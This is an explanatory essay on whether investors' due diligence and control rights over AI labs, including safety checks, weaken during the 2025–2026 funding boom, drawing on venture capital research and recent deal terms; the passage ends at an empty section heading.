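# Does investor due diligence on AI safety weaken during funding booms?

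## What do investors check before funding a company, and what power do they get?

Due diligence is the investigation an investor makes of a company before funding it. AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable general AI models, depend heavily on investors' money, which gives investors some influence over how the labs behave. Safety diligence is the part of the investigation that examines whether a lab's AI could cause serious harm and how the lab guards against it. This part may weaken in a funding boom, when capital is plentiful and investors compete for deals, because a company that can choose among investors has little reason to accept a demanding one.

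Almost all research on how due diligence works concerns ordinary venture capital, and most of it predates the current AI boom. It is still the best guide to what an investor could do at an AI lab.

### From pitch to closing

A venture capital firm, or VC, invests other people's money in young private companies in return for shares. The money comes mainly from institutions called limited partners, such as pension funds, and the firm keeps part of the profits.

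Venture capitalists spend much of their week finding companies. Gompers, Gornall and colleagues (2019) surveyed 885 venture capitalists at 681 firms for *How do venture capitalists make decisions?* The average firm screened 200 companies a year and invested in four. Over 30% of deals came through professional networks and another 20% from other investors. Only 10% began with a company's managers approaching the firm cold.

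Investors invite a company that gets past the first look to pitch, informally and then formally. Fu and Taylor (2024), in *Due Diligence and the Allocation of Venture Capital*, count these meetings as the first steps of diligence. In the next, more formal stage, investors meet more of the staff, call references, talk to customers and outside experts, and build financial models. If they like what they find, they offer a term sheet, a short and mostly non-binding document that proposes a sum of money in exchange for a claim on the company's cash flows and some power over its decisions. After more checking, the two sides settle the final terms, which may differ from the first offer, and the deal closes.

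The whole process can last from a few days to more than a year. In a survey by Gompers and colleagues, cited by Fu and Taylor, VCs reported spending 118 hours on diligence for the average investment. That is about two weeks of one person's time at the 55-hour week the respondents reported. The survey ran from November 2015 to March 2016, according to *How Do Venture Capitalists Make Decisions?*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, so the figure is about a decade old.

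Fu and Taylor list what investors check: the management team, the product and its technology, the size of the market, competitors, the business model, valuation and legal status. In the survey, 95% of firms named the team as an important factor and 47% named it as the most important one, while 74% mentioned the product. A fifth of the VCs did not forecast cash flows, and 9% used no quantitative measure of the deal. Much of diligence is therefore a judgment about people, which is understandable when a company has little history to analyse.

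Investors sometimes skip most of their due diligence. Fu and Taylor describe "round pre-emption", in which an investor does a shortened study without meeting the company or even telling it, then sends an unsolicited term sheet.

### The three channels

Gompers and colleagues divide a venture capitalist's work with a company into screening before the investment, designing the contract, and monitoring afterwards. An investor who cared about AI safety could act at any of these stages. They could turn down a lab that looked reckless, or make the money conditional on changes. They could negotiate control rights, which are powers over the company's decisions, such as board seats, votes and vetoes. After investing, they could monitor the lab and press it to change course.

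The second channel exists because contracts can separate a share of the profits from a share of the power. Kaplan and Stromberg (2003) studied the contracts behind 213 investments that 14 VC firms made in 119 companies between 1986 and 1999. They found that the contracts allocated cash-flow rights, board rights, voting rights and liquidation rights (who gets paid first if the company is sold or fails) separately. VCs typically held about half of the cash-flow rights, founders 30%, and employees and others the rest, but control was divided differently.

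Board seats give investors their most direct power over a company. The board hires and fires top managers and approves strategy. VCs held a majority of seats in 25% of the financing rounds and founders in 14%. In the other 61%, neither side had a majority, and the deciding seats usually belonged to outsiders whom both had agreed on. Board control was among the terms that VCs in the later survey were least willing to negotiate.

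Protective provisions let investors veto actions listed in the contract, such as selling the company or issuing new shares that would rank ahead of theirs. Investors can use a veto to block a decision but not to force one. An investor with a veto over mergers cannot veto the release of a dangerous model unless the contract also lists releases.

Information rights entitle investors to regular reports, usually financial statements and a budget, and often to inspect the company's books. Investors without a board seat rely on these rights to monitor the company. The rights usually cover only finances, so an investor who wanted an AI lab's safety test results would have to ask for them specifically.

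Super-voting shares favour founders. Goodwin's *When Everyone Wants In*, a law firm's note on financing terms at AI companies, gives ten votes per founder share as the typical figure. If every other share has one vote, founders hold a majority of the votes when they own more than one-eleventh of the company. Founders with 20% of the shares would cast 71% of the votes. Founders can win such terms more easily when investors are competing for the deal.

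In 18% of the rounds that Kaplan and Stromberg studied, the voting majority could also change hands after the deal closed, depending on later events. One contract gave the VCs voting control if the company's earnings fell below an agreed amount. Investors generally took over when a company did badly and gave up most of their special powers when it did very well. In 95% of rounds, the investors' shares converted automatically into ordinary common stock if the company went public on good enough terms, typically at a share price at least three times what the investors had paid.

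Investors' powers lapse when a company succeeds, which is a problem for safety because a lab can be commercially successful and dangerous at once. Contracts don't have to work this way. Nearly 9% of the rounds tied some right to non-financial performance, and a contract could in principle shift votes to investors after a failed security audit. But the most common condition Kaplan and Stromberg found was whether the founder stayed with the company, which appeared in over 40% of the rounds. Missed dividend or redemption payments were the next most common, followed by later share sales and financial results.

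VCs in the survey reported spending 18 hours a week, about a third of their working time, monitoring companies they had already funded, and 87% said they gave strategic guidance. They can also be tough on founders. Gompers and colleagues cite earlier research in which only about one-third of VC-backed companies still had a founder as chief executive when they went public. But an investor's powers depend on each other. An investor without information rights or a board seat learns little, and one who learns something alarming but has no vote can only try persuasion or refuse to join the next round.

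Large funding rounds usually have several investors. Kaplan and Stromberg note that one of them typically leads the round and negotiates the terms, and the others invest on the same terms. The other investors therefore get only the protections that the lead investor thought worth asking for.

### What safety diligence would examine

All of this evidence is about venture investing in general, and Fu and Taylor's list of topics has no separate entry for harm to people outside the deal. They describe the purpose of diligence as assessing a company's potential and verifying its claims, and any account of safety diligence has to be inferred from that purpose. AI labs make many claims about safety, which an investor could check much as investors check a revenue figure.

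The obvious place for an investor to start is the lab's tests for dangerous capabilities, which can show whether a model gives real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon, can break into computer networks on its own, or tries to evade human supervision. A reassuring result means little without knowing how the test was done. An investor would want to know who ran the tests, whether outsiders repeated them, whether the testers tried the model with its safeguards switched off, and what result would lead the lab to hold a model back. The most important models to ask about are those the lab has not yet released, and outsiders have the least information about them.

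The next item is the security of the model weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the lab's safeguards. The weights are also among the company's most valuable assets, so investors have a commercial reason to check their security, and I expect ordinary diligence already covers it in some form.

Third, an investor would look for a named person or committee with the authority to stop a release, find out whether the chief executive can overrule them, and ask for a case in which someone used that authority. Part of the answer is in the company's charter and bylaws, which the investor's lawyers read anyway.

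Incident records cover times when a model caused harm or nearly did, an intruder got into the lab's systems, or an employee raised a concern. An empty record could mean that the lab is careful or that it doesn't write incidents down. To find out which, investors would have to talk to current and former staff, as they already do when they check a founder's references.

The last item is the money and staff that a lab gives to safety, including how many people work on it, what share of the lab's computing power they get, how many have left, and how all this compares with the lab's public promises. These are the easiest facts to verify, but they are weak evidence because a budget does not show whether the work is good.

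Few investors could do all this alone. The average firm in the survey by Gompers and colleagues had 14 employees, five of them senior investment professionals. VCs do consult outside experts during diligence, so a firm could hire people to judge a lab's tests if the lab gave them access. An investor who pre-empts a round sees only what the lab has published. A lab's risks also change with each new model, so a check made at closing goes out of date within months, and monitoring after the investment matters more for safety than for an ordinary start-up's prospects.

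### The size of the boom

US venture investment came to $320 billion in 2025, and AI companies took 65.4% of it, according to the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA, 2026). *Global VC Hits $698B Through Q3* (Dominguez, 2026) reports US investment of $515.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026, with 82.7% going to AI. That nine-month total is about 60% higher than the total for all of 2025. Worldwide, *Мировой венчур пошел на рекорд* (2026), an article in the Russian business daily Kommersant, puts the nine-month total at $698.3 billion, twice the figure for a year earlier. The data firm Crunchbase has a slightly lower count of $679 billion, according to *资本即产能* (2026), an analysis on the Chinese business site Huxiu.

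The boom is most extreme in the few companies where safety diligence would matter most. Five companies raised $195.6 billion in the first quarter, according to PitchBook-NVCA (2026). That was 73% of the quarter's $267 billion in US venture investment. OpenAI and Anthropic alone took 43% of the world's venture funding in the first half of the year. Both percentages come from Huxiu.

OpenAI closed its largest round on March 31, 2026, with $122 billion in committed capital at a valuation of $852 billion (OpenAI, 2026). Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank supplied most of the money, and individuals investing through banks supplied more than $3 billion. Amazon agreed to put in $50 billion, but $35 billion depended on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). Anthropic announced its largest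 private round on May 28, raising $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion (Anthropic, 2026). That sum included $15 billion that large cloud companies had committed earlier. Three months before, investors had valued Anthropic at $380 billion (Quartz, 2026).

The median round in Kaplan and Stromberg's sample was $4.5 million. OpenAI's was about 27,000 times as large, before adjusting for inflation, so the figure of 118 hours of diligence and the typical board split may not carry over to a deal of that size.

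Worldwide funding fell 25% in the third quarter to $159 billion, of which AI received $102 billion, or 64%, according to International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026). Yet a record 27 companies raised $1 billion or more that quarter. In November OpenAI raised $15 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to a CNBC report cited in 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). It had first sought a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI secures $11 billion as valuation falls below target* described the lower valuation as a sign of cooling enthusiasm.

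Investors showed no such reluctance that month when Anthropic first sold shares to the public. It priced them at $83, above its target range of $70 to $78, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to IANS's *Anthropic IPO* (2026). Anthropic (2026) reported proceeds of $93.5 billion from the public offering and $26.0 billion from a private sale to seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. This was a stock-market listing, so the venture totals don't include it.

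## Do investors look less closely when capital is abundant?

Investors in ordinary start-ups seem to do less due diligence during a boom. The best evidence comes from Fu and Taylor, who used mobile phone location data to estimate how long investors and start-up employees spent together before each deal. Their data cover venture investing in general and include nothing on safety diligence.

### Measuring diligence with phone signals

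Fu and Taylor measured diligence as the total hours an investor and a start-up spent in meetings in the 18 months before the investment. They estimated these hours from location data that vendors collect from phone apps, using signals within 200 metres of investors' and start-ups' offices between January 2018 and January 2023. They assumed that a phone belonged to an employee if it appeared near the office on at least five working days a month in two different months. They counted a meeting when an investor's phone stayed near a start-up's office for at least ten minutes, or a start-up employee's phone did so near the investor's office. They excluded visits of more than five hours, and cases where an investor seemed to visit more than ten times in a month.

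They began with about 403,000 deals and kept the roughly 22,000 in which a US investor led the round and was funding the start-up for the first time. They excluded investors who joined a round without leading it, because these typically do little or no diligence, and existing investors, because a visit from one could be either monitoring or a check before the next round.

The measure is noisy. The phones recorded no meeting in 95% of the deals, either because nobody met in person or because the phones missed it. In the other 1,015 deals, the median recorded time was 4.3 hours and the average was 32 hours, about 27% of the 118 hours that VCs reported in the survey by Gompers and colleagues. Some checks support the phone data. It shows start-ups pitching to fewer than ten investors in 56% of rounds, compared with 57% in a separate survey of founders.

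The deals with a recorded meeting are unusually local, though. The median distance between the investor's and the start-up's offices was 2.5 kilometres for these deals, against 707 kilometres in the whole sample. So the evidence on hours comes mostly from investors who funded nearby start-ups, and some of the recorded "meetings" may only reflect people being in the area for another reason.

### What happened to the hours in hot markets

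Fu and Taylor found a correlation of -33% between the median hours per deal and the number of venture deals in each quarter, meaning hours tended to be low when deals were plentiful. Investors do much of their checking in the quarter before a deal closes, so Fu and Taylor also matched each quarter's hours with the next quarter's deals. This correlation was -45%, or -66% when they compared quarterly changes in hours and deals. From 2021 onwards, when in-person meetings had largely resumed, the strongest correlation was -85%. Two of their eight correlations were only -6%, both from comparing changes in hours and deals in the same quarter.

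Hours were lowest from the second quarter of 2021 to the first quarter of 2022, at the height of the last boom, and rose sharply in the third quarter of 2022, after deal numbers had collapsed. This fits the theory, but the series covers only about 14 quarters, with the pandemic in the middle.

The comparison of individual deals is more convincing because it can compare deals from the same month. Fu and Taylor measured how hot a sector was by dividing its number of deals in a year by the average of the previous two years. A rise of one standard deviation, such as from 36% to 75% above the recent average, went with 15% to 34% less diligence, depending on what else they controlled for. Diligence hours fell by 13% when the number of other VCs meeting the start-up each month doubled, and by 22% when an investment firm had twice as many recent deals per investment professional.

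These regressions use between 432 and 774 deals each. The result on rival VCs is fragile. In the regressions that controlled for how busy the investor was instead of for distance, the drop from doubling the number of rivals shrank to about 4% and was no longer statistically significant. The result on busy investors held up in every version. Fu and Taylor could not make markets hot at random, so they do not claim that hot markets caused the drop.

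The phone data also leave out video calls, which became common during these years, and any checking that investors did without meeting the start-up's staff. Comparing deals within the same month controls for the general move to video, but not for a tendency to use video more for hot deals. An investor who has only a few days to decide may well prefer a video call to a flight. Part of the measured decline could therefore reflect a switch from meeting in person to meeting by video.

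All these figures come from the November 2024 draft. Fu and Taylor report the same findings in the abstract of the 2025 version, issued through the National Bureau of Economic Research.

Meeting time also varied by type of investor. If deals with no recorded meeting count as zero, traditional VCs averaged 1.7 hours per deal, the venture arms of large companies 0.8, and growth investors and asset managers 0.5 each. Fu and Taylor counted hedge funds as asset managers. The median deal led by an asset manager was $55.7 million, ten times the median for VCs, so some of the investors leading the largest deals spent the least time in meetings. The difference between VCs and corporate arms is less certain, because it was not statistically significant among deals with a recorded meeting.

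Large companies and asset managers are major investors in AI, and Amazon and Nvidia supplied much of OpenAI's largest round. But Fu and Taylor left out companies that invest directly rather than through a venture arm, as well as investors based outside the United States, which would exclude SoftBank's parent company. Their result is a reason to ask how closely such investors look, but it doesn't measure this.

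### Why a careful investor might hurry

An investor can check less in a hot market without being careless. A rival may take the deal while the investor is still checking, and a start-up with several offers can turn away slow investors. Time spent on one company also leaves less for others, which matters more when there are other good companies to look at. VC term sheets usually give the investor a period of exclusivity, but Fu and Taylor note that most diligence happens before the term sheet is signed.

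A made-up example shows how much the risk of losing the deal matters. Suppose the deal is worth $20 million to the investor, and one more week of checking has a 5% chance of exposing a flaw that would lose the investor $50 million. The week is then worth $2.5 million.

In a quiet market, the chance of losing the deal during the week the check takes might be 5%. Waiting then has an expected cost of $1 million, and the investor should do the check. In a hot market the chance might be 40%, which raises the expected cost to $8 million, so the investor should skip the check even though the flaw is just as likely and just as expensive. The decision changes when the chance of losing the deal passes about 12%.

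If every rival also took the extra week, nobody would lose the deal by waiting, and each investor would get extra diligence worth $2.5 million at almost no cost. No investor can arrange this alone. Fu and Taylor similarly suggest that investors may do less diligence than would be best for society. A planner who cared only about funding the right companies would not mind which investor got the deal, and so would presumably check more.

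### What less checking does to results

Fu and Taylor explain their findings with a small model. An investor puts an amount K into a start-up, and the start-up's value rises by aK^θ. Here a is the quality of the match between investor and start-up, which the investor cannot observe, and θ is a number between 0 and 1, so each extra dollar adds less than the one before. Before investing, the investor can buy information of precision τ at a cost of c per unit. The investor chooses K and τ to maximise the expected value of

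aK^θ − K − cτ.

When c goes up, as it does in a hot market, the investor buys less information.

The investor then forms an estimate of the quality, â, and invests (âθ)^(1/(1−θ)). The return on the last dollar is a/â, which equals 1 if the estimate was right, more than 1 if the investor was too pessimistic and invested too little, and less than 1 if the investor was too optimistic and invested too much. Investors in the model make mistakes in both directions, so the average return on the last dollar stays at 1 however little they check, but the spread widens as they check less. The variance of the logarithm of a/â is 1/(ν₀ + τ), where ν₀ is the precision of what the investor knew at the start. If ν₀ is 1, cutting τ from 2 to 1 raises the variance from one third to one half.

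To test this, Fu and Taylor took each start-up's rise in valuation from one round to the next and divided it by the amount invested. This ratio varied more among deals with less diligence. The effect looks small in the full sample, where a one-standard-deviation increase in diligence reduced the spread from 130% to 125%. Among the fewer than 250 deals with both a recorded meeting and a known valuation, the fall in variance was about four times as large. In the strictest comparison, between deals of the same stage in the same industry and month, the full-sample effect was not statistically significant.

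Deals with less diligence did not have lower average returns. Of 15 regressions of returns on diligence, 11 showed no significant relationship, and the other four showed slightly higher returns for deals with less diligence. This helps explain why investors keep doing less diligence in booms. A fund that holds many companies can tolerate a wider spread of returns if the average is the same, so its own results give it little reason to do more.

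Fu and Taylor still put a high value on due diligence. They estimate that doubling the hours would add value equal to about 6% of the money invested, or between 2.5% and almost 20% under other assumptions. On the $166 billion that US venture investors put in during 2023, 6% would be $10 billion. On a $3 million deal, it would be $180,000 for 118 more hours, or $1,525 an hour. A busy VC might reasonably think the time better spent elsewhere. Fu and Taylor warn against taking these amounts literally, since their model leaves out a lot, including how the investor and the founders split the gains.

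If the 6% held for a $1 billion investment in a large AI lab, doubling the diligence would be worth $60 million, enough to pay for many analysts and outside experts. Fear of losing a place in the round would then be a better explanation than cost for why an investor doesn't do more diligence. But the average deal in the sample was only about $20 million, so the estimate may not apply to deals this large.

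### Relying on other investors

An investor in a hurry can also assume that another investor has already checked the company. Aran and Packin (2025) call this "proxy due diligence" in *Due Diligence Dilemma*, borrowing the phrase from the venture capitalist Bill Gurley. A VC sees a respected firm among the existing investors and takes this as evidence that the company is sound. Each investor saves time and keeps a reputation for being easy on founders. But if they all reason this way, perhaps none of them has checked the company.

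Aran and Packin attribute light scrutiny to how venture funds earn money. Around 6% of investments produce about 60% of returns, so missing one great company hurts a fund more than backing several bad ones. Firms with past successes also get better access to the next promising start-up, so a reputation for being slow or difficult hurts them. Aran and Packin argue that when capital is plentiful, investors compete less on price and more on how much freedom they give founders. An investor then has a better chance of winning a deal by asking about a company's vision than by asking hard questions about its accounts or governance.

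According to work by the law scholar Jennifer Fan, investors cut back or stopped the usual reference calls and increasingly skipped background checks. Investors required a formal legal opinion in only about half of venture deals, down from about three-quarters three years earlier. When Morgan Stanley offered its richest clients a $475 million fund of Uber shares before Uber went public, it admitted to "limited due diligence" and had not independently verified the information it passed on.

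Investors can sensibly rely on a lead investor that has examined a company thoroughly, since it would be wasteful for ten other firms to repeat the work. But if the lead examined only some things, or nothing, firms that join the round because of its reputation would not learn that the lead never asked about a lab's safety tests.

Suppose the investor in the example above thinks there is a 60% chance that someone else in the round would already have found the flaw. The chance that an extra week of checking exposes it then falls from 5% to 2%, which makes the week worth $1 million. Waiting also costs $1 million in the quiet market, so the investor no longer gains anything from the extra week even when there is no boom.

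The law does little to correct this. A VC firm normally owes its limited partners a duty of care, but Delaware law, which governs most of these funds, lets the partnership agreement weaken or remove it. Aran and Packin cite a study in which 88% of publicly traded Delaware partnerships and similar entities had either fully waived their managers' duties or removed liability for breaching them. Venture funds are private, so the figure is only a guide, but their agreements also typically excuse honest mistakes.

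A limited partner who sued a VC over weak due diligence would usually have to prove gross negligence or worse, and the VC could defend a rushed review as a business decision made under time pressure. A securities fraud claim requires proof that the firm meant to deceive or, in some courts, was reckless. A breach of contract claim requires a promise to do particular checks, which VCs rarely make. Limited partners also have a practical reason not to complain, because the best funds can choose whose money they take.

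Employees, customers and other outsiders have even weaker claims. Aran and Packin explain in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *When Venture Capital's Speed Runs Ahead of Its Due Diligence* that an outsider must show either a special advisory relationship with the investor or clear evidence that the investor knew of the wrongdoing or deliberately ignored it. An investor's failure to investigate is seldom enough. A fund can also lose no more than it invested, and gains on its successful investments cover losses on the others.

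Weak law can't explain why checks decline in booms, though, since the same rules apply in quiet years. Competition for deals has to explain the decline, and weak law explains why nothing prevents it. Aran and Packin are also concerned mainly with fraud, which brought down the crypto exchange FTX. Fraud threatens the investor's own money, but a lab's safety problem might not, or not before the investor has sold its shares.

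### Do investors prepare earlier instead?

Some investors reject this account. Neumann, in *No, VCs Don't "Skip" Diligence*, calls it a myth that comes back whenever funding slows or a well-funded start-up fails. He accepts that deals move faster in hot markets, but says he doesn't know a single legitimate VC who skips due diligence. He says the best firms finish in time by having partners, associates and analysts work on the same deal at once. He also thinks the myth gives founders an excuse not to ask why investors turned them down, and slower VCs an excuse not to improve.

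A related defence is that investors do the work before the round begins. Jai Das, an investor at the venture firm Sapphire, made this argument about AI start-ups in particular in DP Tribune's *How are VCs handling diligence*, describing the competitive market of 2021. He said investors start tracking promising companies as soon as those companies raise their first seed money, so there is nothing left to check when the next round opens. If he is right, the round pre-emption described earlier looks much less reckless.

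The phone data allow a partial test of Das's claim. Fu and Taylor counted every meeting in the 18 months before an investment. If investors had only held the same meetings earlier, but still within that window, the total would have stayed about the same. It fell when markets were hot. However, investors can also track a company through calls, mutual contacts and product data, which the phone data would not capture.

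The data are a worse test of Neumann's claim, because when several people from a VC firm visited a start-up on the same day, Fu and Taylor counted only the longest visit. A firm that sent five people for one afternoon would therefore appear to have done less diligence than a firm that sent one person for two afternoons. Adding up everyone's time hardly changed the link between diligence and the spread of results, but Fu and Taylor did not report the same check for the effect of hot markets.

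Their finding about busy investors is harder for Neumann to answer. A firm can put all its staff on one hot deal, but not on every deal when they are all hot, and investors with more deals per person spent fewer hours on each. In *VCs Are Spending More Time on Diligence Not Less*, Carta, which does administrative work for investment funds, looked at how quickly more than 2,000 US funds invested their money. The median fund normally invests about 20% of its money each year, but funds that started in 2020 and 2021 had invested 60% after two years. Carta inferred from this speed that they probably weren't doing the diligence they should.

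In the downturn that followed, the reporters Clark and Holmes wrote, the New York investment firm Insight Partners signed an offer to lead a seed round for the Nigerian fintech company Duplo, then withdrew it after making reference checks. They wrote that such reversals had been almost unheard of a year earlier. If investors in the boom had done all their checks before making offers, a slower market should not have produced more unpleasant surprises. However, this is only one deal, and some checks normally come after the term sheet.

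Neumann probably has a point about the best firms. Fu and Taylor found that investors with a better record of successful exits did more diligence, which fits his view that skilled investors still do the work. But he also concedes that a hurried firm won't research every aspect of a start-up and will prioritize what it needs to feel confident about the deal. For safety diligence, this concession matters more than the rest of his argument, because an investor can be confident that an AI lab will make money without knowing whether its models could help someone build a weapon. A firm that works as Neumann describes could therefore do all the research it thinks necessary and still leave out safety.

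### Riskier companies get funded too

Booms also change which companies get money. In *Investment cycles and startup innovation*, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013) followed 12,285 US start-ups that received their first early-stage funding between 1985 and 2004 through the end of 2010. About 27% went bankrupt. Companies that first raised money in hot markets were more likely to fail, but those that went public or were acquired were worth more. The hot-market companies also had more patents and more citations to those patents.

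This pattern matters because people usually take a high failure rate as a sign of careless investing. If investors had simply backed worse companies, the survivors would have been worth less too. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf conclude that investors were instead backing riskier and more novel companies. Rhodes-Kropf told MIT Sloan that in hot times everything that would have been funded before still gets funded, and so do more radical ideas.

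An exciting new technology could attract capital and produce risky companies at the same time, so plentiful money might not be the cause. To test this, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf looked at how much money buyout funds had raised five to eight quarters earlier. Buyout funds purchase established companies, so their fundraising should have little to do with opportunities among start-ups. But pension funds and other limited partners tend to set one budget for private equity as a whole, so when buyout funds raise more, venture funds usually do too. The pattern held when they used only the variation in venture funding that earlier buyout fundraising predicted. This suggests that the money itself leads investors to take more risk, provided buyout fundraising doesn't predict changes in start-ups or in investors' appetite for risk two years later.

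Inexperienced investors who enter during the boom explain only part of the result. The same investors made riskier choices in hot markets than in cold ones, especially the most experienced investors. *Venture Capital Booms and Startup Financing* (Janeway, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2021) reviews a study covering 1975 to 1998 in which the most experienced VCs invested more in sectors as those sectors heated up, and their results did not get worse. It also notes that a rush of new companies followed by mass failure occurred with 46 products that came to market before there was a formal venture capital industry, including radio transmitters and penicillin. A wave of failures after a boom is therefore weak evidence that investors skipped due diligence.

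Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf did not measure diligence, so their work doesn't contradict the phone data, but it offers another explanation for the wider spread of results. Results may vary widely because investors know little about a company or because they know a lot and choose to gamble. Fu and Taylor reply that investors ought to check uncertain companies more closely, so uncertainty alone would make diligence and spread rise together, but they found the opposite. This argument is weaker in a boom, when investors may take bigger gambles and have less time to check them. Investors probably both check less and gamble more when capital is abundant.

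If investors look less closely when capital is abundant, booms reduce checking where it would be most useful. In Fu and Taylor's model, information narrows the spread of results most when the investor starts out knowing little, and investors know least about the novel companies that hot markets favour. An AI lab raising money to train a model more capable than any before it is such a company. Investors can learn little from past experience about what the model will be able to do, and the lab's own tests are among the few things that could inform them.

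## Do investors give up control rights when capital is abundant?

When capital is abundant, investors pay more for their shares, and some also accept less power over the company. The evidence for higher prices is strong, but the evidence on control rights is weaker because most datasets on venture contracts leave out board seats and vetoes, the rights that would matter most at an AI lab. Nearly all of this evidence concerns companies in general rather than AI companies specifically. The main exception is a law firm's description of recent AI deals, which does not mention safety.

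### Paying in price or in power

A company with several willing investors can turn any of them down, so each has to offer better terms. One way is to pay a higher price, which leaves the founders with a larger share. Williams (2017), in *Venture Capital Contract Design*, gives the example of a company raising $2 million. If the two sides value it at $6 million before the investment, the investors get 25% of the shares, and at $8 million they get 20%. An investor can also offer the same price and ask for fewer rights, for instance by dropping a veto over a sale of the company. A company in great demand may get both a higher price and fewer investor rights.

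Scholars and lawyers disagree about whether a boom should affect investors' rights at all. Williams tests three theories.

The irrelevance theory, which comes from law-and-economics scholars, predicts that a shift in bargaining power will change the price of a deal but not who gets the control rights. Suppose a veto is worth $2 million to an investor and costs the founders $1 million in lost freedom. Keeping the veto makes the two sides $1 million better off in total, whichever has more bargaining power. Even in a boom, the founders would do better to accept the veto and charge the investor up to $2 million for it. If the veto cost the founders $3 million, they would pay to remove it even in a slump.

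The direct effect theory, popular with practising lawyers, predicts that the stronger side gets better terms of every kind, even when this makes the deal worth less overall. This can happen because neither side knows exactly what a right is worth to the other, and because businesspeople tend to settle the price first and leave many of the other terms to their lawyers, who can no longer trade a veto for a higher price.

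Law scholars Albert Choi and George Triantis proposed the indirect effect theory, in which a change in price changes which terms are best. Founders who sell shares at a high price keep more of the company and lose more if they waste its money, so investors have less need to restrain them. Strong companies can also wait out low prices, so investors in a slump meet more weak companies and use harsh terms to separate them from strong ones. On this theory, it is sensible for investors to take fewer rights in a boom because they have less need for them.

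### What changed in 5,564 financings

Williams compared these predictions with 5,564 financings from 2004 to 2015, almost all of US companies. The sample included 4,075 sales of shares and 1,489 loans, and most of the loans could convert into shares. The data came from one law firm, which represented the company in every deal. Williams measured companies' bargaining power by how much money limited partners had put into US venture firms over the previous year. The comparisons control for industry, location, type of lead investor and financing round.

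In the share sales, each doubling of the money flowing into venture funds was associated with a valuation about 10% higher. Apart from the amount raised, Williams examined 13 other terms, and only two of them changed. Drag-along rights, which let investors force founders to vote for a sale of the company, appeared in 58% of deals overall. That share fell by about seven percentage points with a doubling of inflows, if Williams used natural logarithms, as is usual. Dividend terms also shifted slightly in the founders' favour.

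The other 11 terms hardly changed. One of them, the right to make the company buy back the investors' shares, appeared in 22% of deals. The estimate is precise enough that a fall of more than about two points per doubling is unlikely.

Loan terms responded more, with seven of 14 changing. A doubling of inflows was associated with an interest rate about 0.8 percentage points lower, against an average of 6.9%. Warrants, which let the lender buy extra shares at a set price, became about 13 percentage points less common, from a third of loans. One change favoured investors. More loans converted into shares at a discount, although the discounts were smaller.

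Williams concludes that the irrelevance theory is wrong and that the direct and indirect effect theories are each partly right. Dividends and warrants mainly transfer money between the two sides, so changes in them fit the direct effect theory. Drag-along rights also discourage founders from taking reckless risks, so changes in them fit the indirect effect theory.

That conclusion is convincing for loans. For share sales, the results look closer to the irrelevance theory than Williams allows, since the price changed and most other terms did not. With 15 terms to test, chance could easily produce one positive result, and the dividend finding is weak enough to be due to chance. The drag-along finding is much stronger. But all deals in the same quarter share one figure for inflows, and Williams's margins of error do not account for this, so every result may look more certain than it is.

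The larger problem for judging control is that the data omit board seats and protective provisions, which Williams calls the most important missing terms. Drag-along rights, among the closest terms in the data to control rights, became more favourable to founders. Lawyers told Williams that investors usually discuss board seats and valuation together before they offer a term sheet, so the two sides can trade one for the other. One lawyer said a popular product mostly raises the price, while an experienced founder mostly gets more control. If so, the amount of money in the market may affect control less than it affects price.

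### The limited partners' side

Limited partners bargain in a similar way with the venture firms they fund. Gompers and Lerner (1996), in *The Use of Covenants*, studied 140 agreements that set up venture funds. The number of covenants, or clauses restricting what a fund's managers may do, varied widely among the agreements, even though the funds had similar aims and structures.

Gompers and Lerner considered two explanations for the use of covenants. Covenants cost money to negotiate and enforce, so limited partners might use them only where managers have strong reasons to act against their investors' interests. Their use might also depend on supply and demand. When more money flows into venture capital, the number of experienced fund managers cannot grow quickly, so managers can demand better terms, including looser restrictions. Gompers and Lerner found evidence for both explanations.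 *The two-"cycles" of venture capital*, an article on a hedge fund website, reports that after years of high returns, venture capitalists could dictate terms to their limited partners and kept nearly all the decision-making power.

Abundant capital therefore strengthens a VC's position with its limited partners, the institutions that supply the money, and weakens its position with founders. A pension fund that wanted its venture firms to demand safety commitments from AI labs would find it hardest to insist during a boom, when the firms would also find it hardest to get those commitments.

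### What founders ask for in AI deals

Goodwin described the terms of the most contested AI financings in May 2026. Founders get a majority of board seats, or seats with extra votes, and keep them even if they stop working at the company. They also get super-voting shares and vetoes over mergers, later financings, major changes in the company's direction, and the hiring and firing of executives.

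Investors' protective provisions shrink at the same time. A common change limits their veto over a sale to cases where they would get back less than a set multiple of their money. With a threshold of three times, investors who put in $100 million could block a sale that paid them $200 million but not one that paid them $400 million. They are still protected against a bad price, but above the threshold they can't block a sale for other reasons, such as how the buyer would handle a dangerous model.

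Founders' vetoes could matter for safety too, although Goodwin does not discuss this. A founder who can veto a major change of direction could stop investors from slowing the lab down. A veto over firing executives could protect a chief executive who had overruled the safety staff.

These founder vetoes are usually narrower than the ones investors normally get, and none of the terms is new. Goodwin says that founders now ask for them more often, in bundles and in earlier rounds. The founders of Google, Facebook and Snap had the most leverage when their companies went public. Goodwin says founders of the most sought-after AI companies reach that point at the first institutional round, when professional investment firms first invest, or even earlier.

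That timing makes the terms more durable. Williams notes that venture terms are "sticky", so a term in one round is likely to reappear in the next. Later investors may put in a thousand times as much money and still inherit the structure the first ones accepted. The first investors also know the least, since the lab may not have trained a model yet. Investors in older venture contracts gave up their powers once a company had succeeded, whereas investors in these AI deals give them up in advance.

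At least one item on Goodwin's list, a founder-controlled board after a first round, is normal rather than a concession. Ewens and Malenko (2025), in *Board Dynamics over the Startup Life Cycle*, found that founders control the typical board when a start-up is formed. Independent directors join the median board after the second financing and hold the deciding vote, and VCs take control at later stages. But founders in some AI deals now obtain rights that could stop investors from taking control later.

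Goodwin says these terms appear only in a narrow part of the market, where investors compete hardest or where the founders' record gives them credibility. Elsewhere, deals still usually include vetoes that favour investors. Goodwin says the new terms could spread as other founders cite them as precedents. Its note doesn't give the number of deals it is based on, and it carries a disclaimer that it may be considered advertising. A law firm that wants founders as clients has some reason to make their prospects look good.

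### Deal terms since the last boom

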